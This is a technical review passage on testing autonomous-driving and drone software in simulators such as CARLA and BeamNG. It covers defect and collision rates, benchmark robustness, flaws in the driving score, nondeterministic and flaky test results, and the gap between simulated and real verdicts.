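In a typical test, the ego vehicle approaches the junction from just far enough away to brake in time. Another car is arriving on the main road, and a third vehicle stands beyond the junction. Li and colleagues calculated how far away both had to be for the ego vehicle to go safely. For example, Apollo needs about 5 seconds to cover 20 metres from a standing start. A car at the 80 km/h speed limit covers 111 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far away. They varied both distances between 0 and 320 metres, using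 smaller steps wherever the software's decision changed. Any crash in these tests was avoidable because the ego vehicle could always have waited, whereas many automated searches produce unavoidable crashes.

Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27.3%) ended in some kind of defect. Adding up the results for each program gives:

| Autopilot | Tests | Tests with a defect | Tests with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
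| Apollo 8.0 | 4,654 | 1,419 (30.5%) | 23 (0.5%) |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 515 (22.7%) | 184 (8.1%) |
| CARLA's autopilot | 3,294 | 743 (22.6%) | 395 (12.0%) |
| LGSVL's autopilot | 4,289 | 1,285 (30.0%) | 803 (18.7%) |

Apollo had the highest defect rate and by far the lowest collision rate. Nearly half its defects (667) were lane-change tests in which the software itself failed. In another 212, it stopped partway through the lane change and blocked the other car. Most of the rest were breaches of junction rules, such as being in the junction at the same time as another car. Across all the tests, only 1,405 (9.7%) ended in a collision, so quoting the 27.3% defect rate as a crash rate overstates crashes almost threefold.

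The tests cluster around the hardest decisions, so their collision rates don't estimate how often these programs would crash in traffic. Several collisions can also come from one mistake, as all eight of Apollo's collisions while merging did. Apollo's car began at rest with the other car 90 metres away, waited too long, and pulled out just as the other car arrived. The eight tests differed only in the distance to the vehicle beyond the junction, which was always at least 90 metres.

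A program can also get a good result by not attempting the manoeuvre being tested. Autoware had no defects in its 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. Li and colleagues traced this to Autoware's rule for a safe gap. If the ego vehicle slows to a stop, the rule requires a gap of 3v + v²/2 metres to a car approaching at v metres per second. The second term is the distance that car would need to stop if it braked very gently, at 1 m/s². At 80 km/h the rule requires 313 metres, and the largest gap in the tests was 320 metres.

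Apollo's behaviour was sometimes inconsistent. When merging at 15 m/s, it went ahead safely in most tests where the other car was 65 to 80 metres away, but waited when the other car was 90 to 150 metres away. The nearer car had no time to move over within its lane, so it stopped and let Apollo in, while the more distant car steered past. Testers therefore can't safely assume that software that handles a tight gap will also handle a wider one.

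These results concern the software's driving decisions, not its vision, because Apollo, Autoware and CARLA's autopilot ran on CARLA and received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator. To make runs repeatable, Li and colleagues switched off Apollo's multithreading and changed how Autoware schedules its modules. They accept that commercial systems are probably built with more care than these open-source ones. The faults are evidence about the open-source programs, and a reason to ask other developers to run the same tests.

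### Campaigns since 2025

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduces a fuzzer that tries to identify which parts of a scene lead to violations, and tests it on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL. Apollo 7.0 was out by December 2021, and LGSVL is no longer maintained. Failures found in this set-up may help compare search methods, but they reveal little about the current version of Apollo.

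*FuzzSense* (2025) alters the sensor data instead of the traffic. It runs Autoware in AWSIM, a simulator built on Unity, and distorts a patch of the lidar data at different positions around the car. Distorting a patch close to the car and in its path disrupted the planned route. This may not be a fault in Autoware, since a car that detects something solid ahead ought to react. A stronger test would check whether the software detects that its camera and lidar disagree.

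Cheng and colleagues describe failures of newer kinds of driving software in CARLA. A car driven by a system based on a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) stood still for a long time because the system mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another test, three cars running the same software got stuck waiting for each other. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, which could matter for a company that runs a fleet on one program.

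### Learned drivers in unfamiliar situations

Many newer driving programs learn from examples, and some use a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. CARLA's original 2017 experiment compared two learned driving programs with a conventional modular system. The hardest task was to reach a destination among other cars and pedestrians. In the town used for training, the modular system succeeded in 77% of attempts, the network that imitated human drivers in 83%, and the one that learned by trial and error in 7%, despite about 12 simulated days of practice. In a new town, the rates fell to 24%, 38% and 2%. New weather in the familiar town made little difference.

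In the experiment, new streets were much harder for these drivers than new weather. The success rates don't measure how safely the cars drove, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues also reported the average distance between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the sidewalk.

Later benchmarks added traffic rules and many more events, at first on long routes. A low score on a long route can have several causes, so Bench2Drive (2024) uses short routes with one scenario each. It reports a success rate and a driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions. The best learned drivers now get driving scores above 84 out of 100.

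High scores on Bench2Drive may partly reflect memorization, because developers train their models on the same kinds of scenario that the benchmark uses. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced a benchmark to check this, with 100 pairs of short routes in one large CARLA town. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one has a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes something about it. For example, a deer crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a roadworks site lacks its warning sign.

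Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers three times each. They also ran a rule-based expert program, which reads exact positions from the simulator and which they had extended to handle the new scenarios. These are the success rates:

| Driver | Standard route | Changed route | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
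| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The paper's main figure, an average drop of 22.8%, is a relative change. *BLUE* (2026), which describes another learned driver, gives the formula as 100 × (changed − standard) / standard. The seven drivers' average success rate fell from 63% to 48%, or 15 percentage points. A relative measure can make a weak driver look robust. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but it was already low on the standard routes, at 24.7.

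The drop in performance depended heavily on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues measured the four best learned driving systems by the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, an average that is low if either number is low. This combined score fell by 53.6% in scenarios that called for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, by about 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 7.2% when it had to slow down for something with an unfamiliar appearance.

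The details suggest that the drivers had learned cues specific to CARLA. TransFuser++, which has lidar as well as a camera, handled some roadworks but scored zero once the main warning sign was removed. PlanT 2.0 went from a perfect score to zero when the traffic cones were missing. Poor vision can't explain this failure, because PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane. In the most extreme scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road on it. All four drivers went from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and so should still detect a wall with a photograph on it.

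SimLingo, a vision-language model with one front camera, also did poorly when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, colliding in 87% of cases. Its written explanations often referred to a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

Simulated tests can deduct points for mistakes that aren't dangerous. When stop signs were partly covered with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped further back from the line than CARLA's rule allows, which a passenger would probably not have minded.

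The pairs are strong evidence that these seven drivers, as trained, rely on patterns that small changes can break. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that success in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for success on real roads. The claim that it is necessary seems doubtful, because a network trained only on real footage might do badly on CARLA's computer graphics and still drive well on a real street.

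### What the driving score hides

For a single route, the driving score is:

driving score = R × P

The driving score is R × P. R is the percentage of the route the car completed. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. CARLA's public leaderboard has used 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42.

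This scoring method works reasonably well when the road is open, but it can rank cars wrongly when the right decision is to stop. If parked cars completely block the road 39% of the way along the route, a car that stops in front of them scores 39. A car that rams one of them, pushes it aside and finishes the route scores 60, or 36 if it hits both. Which car scores higher depends on how many collisions the simulator counts and where along the route the blockage is.

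Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, showed that this happens in practice. In CARLA they placed two parked cars on either side of the road and narrowed the gap in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide. Bulat and colleagues added room for mirrors and a safety margin, and counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. That made eight widths passable and four blocked. Each driver tried each width three times:

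| Driver | Mean driving score, passable widths | Mean driving score, blocked widths | Stops in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in every blocked run and had the best score on those widths, 52.2. The three drivers that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive, which also never stopped and pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres, had the lowest score of all. But in at least one run on the fully closed road, it scored 54.5, while TFv6, which stopped, scored 39.1. So the driving score can rank a driver that rams obstacles either above or below one that stops.

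To separate these behaviours, Bulat and colleagues measured commitment, the probability that the driver attempts the passage, and competence, the probability that it gets through without touching anything. The boundary for each is the width at which the probability crosses one half. The expert's two boundaries were both 3.14 metres, so it attempted only gaps that it could clear. TFv6's commitment boundary was 2.82 metres and its competence boundary was 2.84 metres. SimLingo attempted every width, including the closed road, but its competence boundary was 3.38 metres, so it usually failed to clear narrower gaps.

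Their summary measure is decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed cleanly + share of blocked cases in which the driver stopped)

A driver that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Bulat and colleagues also used the measure on a warehouse robot in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, where it exposed a side effect of extra training. In one set of aisles, the robot passed cleanly in 11 of 35 passable runs and stopped in all 15 blocked ones, which gives ½ × (0.31 + 1) = 0.66. After further training, it passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but drove into the obstacle in all 15 blocked ones, for a score of 0.50. Counting only successful passages would have shown an improvement.

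For the cars, Bulat and colleagues averaged decision accuracy over the parked-car test and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic. The expert scored 0.74 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.81), and TFv6, the best learned driver, scored 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68). BridgeDrive had the lowest accuracy, 0.26, although its driving score was the fourth highest in the comparison. The left turns were the hardest part, so a driver that reliably stops for a parked car may still turn into moving traffic. In 29 cases, the right decision was to wait because the gap between oncoming cars was too short. The expert waited 13 times, TFv6 6 times, BridgeDrive 3 times, and the other learned drivers never.

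The expert is an unreliable benchmark. In another test, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left enough room to pass. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's demonstrations. Gerstenecker and colleagues use an expert of this kind to check that a new scenario can be solved, but that check would have wrongly rejected this one. The driving score was misleading again. It ranked the expert highest and TransFuser++ lowest among the expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and TransFuser++, although only TransFuser++ ever got past cleanly. TransFuser++ lost points mainly because it did not attempt the harder cases.

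Decision accuracy also depends on human choices, such as the 2.30-metre limit and how much spare time a safe left turn needs. When Bulat and colleagues varied these within reasonable ranges, the expert stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, but the order in the middle changed. Small differences between drivers mean little, because each driver had only three runs at each setting and outcomes vary between identical runs. The method also takes a lot of computing time, about 220 hours on one graphics chip for the seven drivers.

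### Drones

Published results on flying software are much scarcer than on driving software, and fewer of them count failures. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *UAVs Meet LLMs* that a drone moves in three dimensions and sees the same object from changing angles and heights, which makes perception and planning harder. They also note that most drones still depend on human operators, so there is less autonomous software to test.

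The choice of simulator limits what a drone test can find. Gazebo is good enough for checking whether a drone with the PX4 autopilot follows its mission or lands on command. But passing an obstacle course in Gazebo is weak evidence that a camera-guided drone would recognise a real tree or wire, because the simulated images are not realistic enough.

Some informative results concern the autopilot's logic rather than its vision. An autopilot is always in one mode, such as hovering, flying a mission or returning home, and rules determine when it may switch. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents SaFUZZ, a fuzzer for small drones that looks for failures in these switches. It derives its pass-or-fail rules from the modes and the permitted switches between them. Among other problems, it found that the software handled mode-change commands inconsistently.

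The SaFUZZ researchers then flew real drones, and four of the six faults they had seen in simulation appeared again. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the failsafe, its automatic response to trouble such as a lost radio link. Both functions exist to protect people when something else has gone wrong, so it's worrying that the simulator was misleading about them. With only six faults, the true share of simulated faults that also occur in real flight could be between about 20% and 95%. The field tests also can't show which faults the simulation missed.

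Researchers often use AirSim to study drones that follow spoken or written directions. According to Tian and colleagues, language models now help these drones navigate, perceive and plan. Benchmarks usually count a flight as a success if it ends near the goal. This measures whether the drone understood its instructions, but a flight can succeed even if the drone passes a metre from a balcony.

In CARLA-Air's demonstration, a drone landed on the roof of a moving car in Unreal Engine. This showed that the combined simulator can run such a task, but not how reliable the landing software is. To measure that, testers would have to repeat the landing many times with different car speeds, winds and delays.

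The commitment and competence curves could be applied to drones with little change. Testers could narrow the gap between two buildings until the drone no longer fits, and record the widths at which it stops attempting the gap and at which it starts to touch the walls. The limits measured in AirSim would probably be too optimistic, because the default flight model leaves out how air behaves close to a surface, so a drone that scraped through a narrow gap in the simulator might hit the wall in a real one.

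## Does the same test give the same verdict twice?

The same test in CARLA often gives different verdicts. Ten runs of one scenario, with the same driving software and settings, can include a clean drive, a light bump and a serious crash. Software engineers call a test flaky if its verdict changes between runs even though its specification stays the same. A flaky test makes it hard to tell whether an update fixed a fault or the car passed the second time by chance.

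### Repeatable results can still be wrong

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four easily confused terms. A simulation is deterministic if the same starting state and the same actions always produce exactly the same result. Precision is how closely repeated runs agree. Tolerance is the largest disagreement the tester will accept. Accuracy is how close the average result is to a reference, usually the real world. The paper compares a simulator to a factory, which never makes two identical parts, so engineers set a limit and reject the parts that exceed it.

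A simulator can be precise, giving the same result every time, and still be inaccurate. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes 16 times in a laboratory, then repeated the test in seven robot simulators. The cubes' final positions differed from the real ones by an average of 2.520 cm in ManiSkill and 3.970 cm in MJX. Neither figure changed between repeated runs, to three decimal places. The other five simulators were less accurate. Repeating a test can therefore reveal poor precision but not poor accuracy.

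### Where the differences come from

Chance and colleagues point out that rounding, which is often blamed when the same test gives different results, causes variation only when something changes the order of the calculations. A computer that stores about 16 significant digits calculates (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1 and 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) as 0, but it gets the same answer every time it repeats either calculation.

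Thread scheduling can make two runs of the same test differ. A game engine divides its work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, and the operating system decides which thread runs when. If two threads add up the forces on a car and finish in a different order in the next run, the total may differ in its last digit. A heavily loaded computer interrupts threads more often, so the order is more likely to change.

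Variable time steps cause much larger differences. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop, but Euler's method gives about 14.1 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 14.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. If the length of the steps depends on how busy the computer is, the stopping distance can change from one run to the next.

Collisions magnify tiny differences between runs. The engine calculates a bounce from the exact overlap and angle of the two objects, so two cars that meet at almost the same angle in both runs may slide off in different directions each time.

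Path-finding can also vary. CARLA's pedestrians find their way with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising route. When two routes look equally good, CARLA appears to choose between them by the order of entries in an internal queue, which is repeatable unless a change to the computer's software alters that order.

The connection to the software under test adds variation if the simulator doesn't wait for the software's response. At 50 km/h, a car starts braking 0.7 metres further along the road if the braking command arrives one 0.05-second tick later than in the previous run.

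The driving software itself may also behave differently from run to run. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 repeats of one simulation, with and without sensor noise. The results varied even without noise, partly because the solver in the car's motion controller is not deterministic.

### A thousand repeats at one junction

Chance and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs in CARLA 0.9.6, using synchronous mode with a fixed tick of 0.05 seconds, as CARLA's developers recommend. Cars and pedestrians at a T-junction followed fixed routes marked out every 10 centimetres. The tests included no driving software, so it couldn't add variation. They also ran other programs to load the processor and graphics chip at levels from 0 to 95%.

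They set a tolerance of 1 cm. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a tolerance of a trillionth of a metre would reject runs over harmless rounding. They repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times and logged every position ten times a second. For each road user at each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of its position across the repeats, and they reported the largest value:

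| Road users | Collision | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | None | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars | Car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | None | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians | None | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
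| Two pedestrians | Pedestrian and pedestrian | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Without a collision, the cars stayed within the tolerance until the load passed about 75%. In the two scenarios where a car hit something, the cars exceeded the tolerance after the impact at every load, and before it only at loads above about 75%. In the pedestrian collision, which happened about 6 seconds into the run, the path of the car that hit the pedestrian began to vary between runs at once. The other car's path began to vary about 5 seconds later, so a collision can disturb traffic that had no part in it.

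Chance and colleagues found that the engine's own settings for better determinism made no significant difference to the variation. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to a single processor core gave only about a 2% improvement.

They reported the maximum rather than the average because large deviations are rare. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were more than about 10 cm off. The average deviation would be about 0.03 cm, which looks excellent. Even 100 repeats would probably have missed the problem, because if three runs in 1,000 go wrong, a batch of 100 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

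Their measure only partly solves this. It reports the standard deviation for the worst road user at the worst moment, but that figure still pools all 1,000 runs. If three runs were 10 cm off and the rest agreed, the standard deviation would be about 0.55 cm, within the tolerance. A tester who worries about rare deviations should also record how far the most extreme run is from the rest.

The 75% limit was measured on one computer with an old version of CARLA, so it isn't a general rule. Chance and colleagues recommend that testers measure the limit on their own machines and suggest staying below 50% if the application needs more precision.

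### What happens with driving software in the loop

A spread of 59 cm after a crash can't change the verdict of a rule that forbids collisions, because the car has already broken it. It can change anything measured afterwards, including CARLA's driving score. Bulat and colleagues ran one variant of a scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Two of the runs used exactly the same command. All five matched exactly until a collision, then split into two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The lower score is 0.6 times the higher one, and 0.6 is the penalty factor for hitting a vehicle, so the whole difference may be one extra collision that the simulator counted in only some runs.

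The 21.5-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst drivers on the blocked road in the same study. Bulat and colleagues therefore treated each run as a random draw, pooled the runs at each setting, and calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded runs many times to see how much the result changes. On their set-up, the warehouse simulations in Isaac Sim were bit-for-bit identical, so the only variation there came from the robot's software.

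Runs can also diverge long before any collision. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 short scenarios in CARLA 0.9.15. They also compared the sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs, step by step. Runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them within the first three observations, so the likely source is how CARLA sets up a scenario. This seems to conflict with the matching runs that Bulat and colleagues saw, possibly because Osikowicz and colleagues compared raw sensor data, including lidar, from which CARLA drops some points at random.

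The reported similarity between runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, a figure that makes the runs look more different than they were. The measure multiplies together the similarity of every observation and every command. With one of each per tick, 12 seconds at 20 ticks a second give 480 factors, so the product falls below 10% even if each pair of observations or commands is 99.5% alike.

More worryingly, the ten runs did not all produce the same infractions in 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of these had three or more different outcomes. In one scenario, a car on a three-lane motorway cuts in front of the ego vehicle. In some runs, the other car pulled well ahead first and then caused a severe crash that ended the test. In others, it was still behind when it moved over, and the ego vehicle recovered from a gentler collision and finished the route.

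Under this strict definition, a scenario counts as flaky if the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others, even though it fails a rule against collisions every time. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail is therefore at most 43.6%, and probably lower.

The variation was concentrated in the number of collisions with vehicles and the number of failures to keep up with traffic. Red-light violations hardly varied and stop-sign violations did not vary at all, so a single run is a much more reliable measure of whether the software obeys red lights and stop signs than of whether it avoids other cars. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, which may explain part of the difference.

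Osikowicz and colleagues also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with its own simple driver. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, which shows that a driving simulator can be nearly repeatable. But the traffic, driver and rules were all simpler than in CARLA, so MetaDrive might not be as steady with TransFuser++ on a busy street.

Averages over many scenarios are steadier than single results. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, a simulator that draws its scenes from real recordings. Small variations in the graphics chip's calculations moved the first planned path by a few centimetres, and the loop amplified the difference. Single-run scores had a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100 on one chip model and 16 points between different models. When the researchers reran 55 scenarios on a different chip model, the average changed by only 1.4 points. The 95% interval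 for that change was −4.4 to 7.3, so a benchmark of this size couldn't reliably separate two drivers whose averages differ by 3 points.

### Flaky failures can be real failures

One response to flaky tests is to discard them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers removed them from their dataset.

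Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give good reasons not to assume that the same test will give the same verdict twice. They distinguish soft flakiness, in which a measured value such as the closest distance changes between runs, from hard flakiness, in which the change crosses the line between pass and fail. If a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from other cars and two runs give closest distances of 2.1 and 1.6 metres, the test is soft flaky. If they give 0.6 and 0.3 metres, it is also hard flaky.

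They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran each test ten times. They had already fixed the random seeds and made the simulators wait for the software. The share of hard flaky tests depended on the rule:

| Simulator and driving software | Hard flaky tests |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its own autopilot | 4–16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular program | 0–6% |
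| CARLA with TransFuser, a single network | 0–40% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot, in traffic | 22–74% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot, lane keeping only | 1% |

The autopilot in BeamNG, a driving game and simulator, gave very inconsistent results in traffic and very consistent results on an empty road, so a flakiness rate applies only to a particular combination of simulator, program and task. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot did better than TransFuser because its separate controller smooths out small errors in the networks' outputs.

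They then watched all the repeats of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. Only one test included a physically impossible run, in which the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In 28 tests, the driving was ordinary but varied between runs, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. In the remaining 11, vehicles lost control, for example by suddenly turning in circles. Amini and colleagues would keep those tests as well, but the failures need diagnosis because the fault may lie in the simulator or its simple autopilot.

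A tester who discards a test because it fails in only three runs out of ten hides a possible accident. Two runs often miss such cases. For CARLA's autopilot, two runs revealed only 37% of the tests that ten runs showed to be soft flaky, and four runs revealed 66%. Amini and colleagues also trained a program to predict flakiness from a test's description and the result of one run. For Pylot, it found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky.

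Repeating tests also uncovers more failures. Running each of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios once revealed 19 in which Pylot came too close to another car. Running each ten times revealed 66, but it took ten times as many simulations, so it found fewer failing scenarios per run. Repeats are the better use of computer time when the tester already has a suspicious scenario, but a tester still looking for one often does better to try new scenarios.

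Flakiness also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test, reruns it, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It assumes that one run is enough to show whether a test fails. If a failure occurs in only half the runs, the method will often treat a harmless part as essential because the failure happened not to appear when that part was removed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) replaces the single run with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. A faster version makes several cuts based on few runs, checks the result later with repeated runs, and undoes cuts if the failure has disappeared.

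The method was tested on lift-scheduling software, a small wheeled robot in Gazebo and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts removed stretches in which chance differences built up. The study did not show this for CARLA, but the same effect should occur there. If a car fails at a junction after four minutes of traffic, a test that starts 10 seconds before the junction leaves the traffic much less time to diverge between runs.

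### The same road in another simulator

A failure that can be repeated reliably in one simulator may not occur in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes an early check for this, which repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that such studies have mostly been unable to reproduce one simulator's failures in another.

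In one example, the same lane-keeping network drove a 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators: Udacity's, which the company made for an online course; Donkey, which models a small remote-controlled car; and BeamNG. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator and left it in the other two.

One way to use this disagreement is to trust only the failures that occur in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced "digital siblings", a method that searches for failures separately in two simulators and then prioritizes those on which both agree. The pair predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone. Because the digital twin is itself a simulator, this shows that two simulators can predict failures in a third.

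Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators during the search. It scores the road by how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each simulator and how closely the two results agree, then breeds new roads from the best ones. A failure counts as valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator.

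More than half the failures from a single simulator did not recur elsewhere. Flakiness probably explains little of this, since Amini and colleagues found that only 1% of lane-keeping tests in BeamNG were hard flaky. The advantage over digital siblings is small, and the tests covered only lane keeping on an otherwise empty road.

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure which appears in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving software. This holds only if the simulators have different errors. Suppose the software fails on 100 roads in one simulator, and 30 of those failures are real defects while 70 come from the simulator's own errors. A second simulator reproduces 27 of the real defects. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it might also reproduce 7 of the false failures, so 27 of the 34 shared failures (79%) would be real. If the two simulators share most of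 their errors, the second might reproduce 42 of the false failures. There would then be 69 shared failures, twice as many, but only 39% of them would be real.

A higher rate of agreement between simulators can therefore mean better evidence or just more similar simulators. Udacity's simulator and Donkey are both built on Unity, so they share a physics engine and a renderer. Even simulators on different engines tend to have the same gaps, such as clean camera lenses and simplified tyres. Agreement between CARLA and BeamNG should count for more than agreement between two simulators on the same engine, but neither kind of agreement can replace a test with a physical vehicle.

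The assumption can also be wrong when simulators disagree. If only one of three simulators models how a wet road reduces grip, a car that brakes too late in the rain will fail only in that simulator. MultiSim would treat this failure as invalid. A safety team should investigate a failure that appears in only one simulator, and discard it only after finding the simulator's error.

### Running tests that vary

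Some variation is easy to remove. Testers should use synchronous mode with a fixed tick, fix every random seed, and keep the same simulator and engine versions throughout a study. They should also close other programs and record the processor and graphics load during each run. To measure the remaining variation, they can send vehicles along fixed routes without driving software, repeat the run at several loads, and compare the largest deviation with the chosen tolerance, following the procedure of Chance and colleagues.

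The next step is to check the driving software for flakiness before the main experiment. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 random scenarios 10 times each, which takes about 25 hours at 5 minutes a run. Ten runs are a minimum, because a car that crashes one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

Testers should then report how many runs failed, with an interval. Three failures in ten runs give an interval of about 11% to 60% for the failure rate. If an updated program fails five runs in ten and the old version failed two in ten, the update may be worse, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three if the failure rate had not changed. When the aim is to find faults rather than estimate a rate, the worst run matters most, and one genuine crash in ten runs is enough to open an investigation.

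The measurements should stop at the first collision, because everything after it varies too much to compare between runs, including the number of further collisions and any score that depends on it. Judging what the software does after a crash, such as whether it stops and stays stopped, therefore needs separate tests with many more repeats.

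## Do simulated verdicts hold for real vehicles?

A simulated verdict can be the same across a hundred runs and three simulators and still be wrong about the real vehicle. To check it, researchers have to stage the same situation in simulation and in reality and compare the outcomes, which is expensive. In the best-known comparison with a full-size car, 1 in 15 track runs was unsafe in situations that had passed in simulation. With small model cars, 25 of 86 tests that passed in simulation failed in reality.

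### The parts of the gap

The difference between a simulator and a road has several parts:

- Appearance is how the scene looks to a camera, including the light, the wear on the lane paint and the clutter behind the kerb.
- Sensor physics is what happens between the scene and the data, such as lens blur, laser pulses lost on black paint and radar echoes off guard rails.
- Vehicle dynamics is how the car or drone moves after a command, which depends on things like tyre grip, wind and slack in the steering.
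- Timing is the delay between a sensor reading and the moment the brakes or motors act on it.
- The behaviour of other road users includes whether a pedestrian hesitates and whether the driver behind lets the car in.

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, sorted 235 peer-reviewed studies that try to measure or shrink the gap for automated cars. CARLA was the most common simulator, with 45 studies. Of the 235, 84 dealt only with perception (both appearance and sensor physics), 51 only with the driving scenario, 21 only with the vehicle's motion and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Only two studies modelled the processing time of the car's computer. None focused mainly on localization, the car's estimate of its own position.

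In the mapping, 107 studies measured sensor data or perception, 96 measured the car's path or speed, 37 measured vehicle dynamics, and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Sixty-one studies measured more than one of these, and three measured all four. Only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how rendered images differ from photographs, but much less about when those differences change a verdict.

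A large difference between the simulator and the real vehicle may not change the verdict, but even a small one can if the test is close. In the earlier braking example, the car stops 1.2 metres short of the pedestrian, a distance it covers in about 90 milliseconds at 50 km/h. A simulator that left out a delay longer than that would report a pass where the real car would crash.

### Too harsh and too lenient

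If a simulator is too harsh, software that would have coped in reality can fail in it, and engineers spend time on a fault that doesn't exist. If it is too lenient, software can pass when the real vehicle would have failed, and the danger goes undetected.

Testers are much more likely to notice harsh errors than lenient ones because they investigate failures. A team that restages a simulated crash on a test track soon learns whether the real car crashes too, but hardly anyone restages the thousands of simulated passes. A lenient error can therefore survive a long test campaign, and the first sign of it may be an accident. A study that repeats only simulated failures on the track can't measure leniency, so the most useful comparisons also repeat some passes.

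### AirSim against real flights

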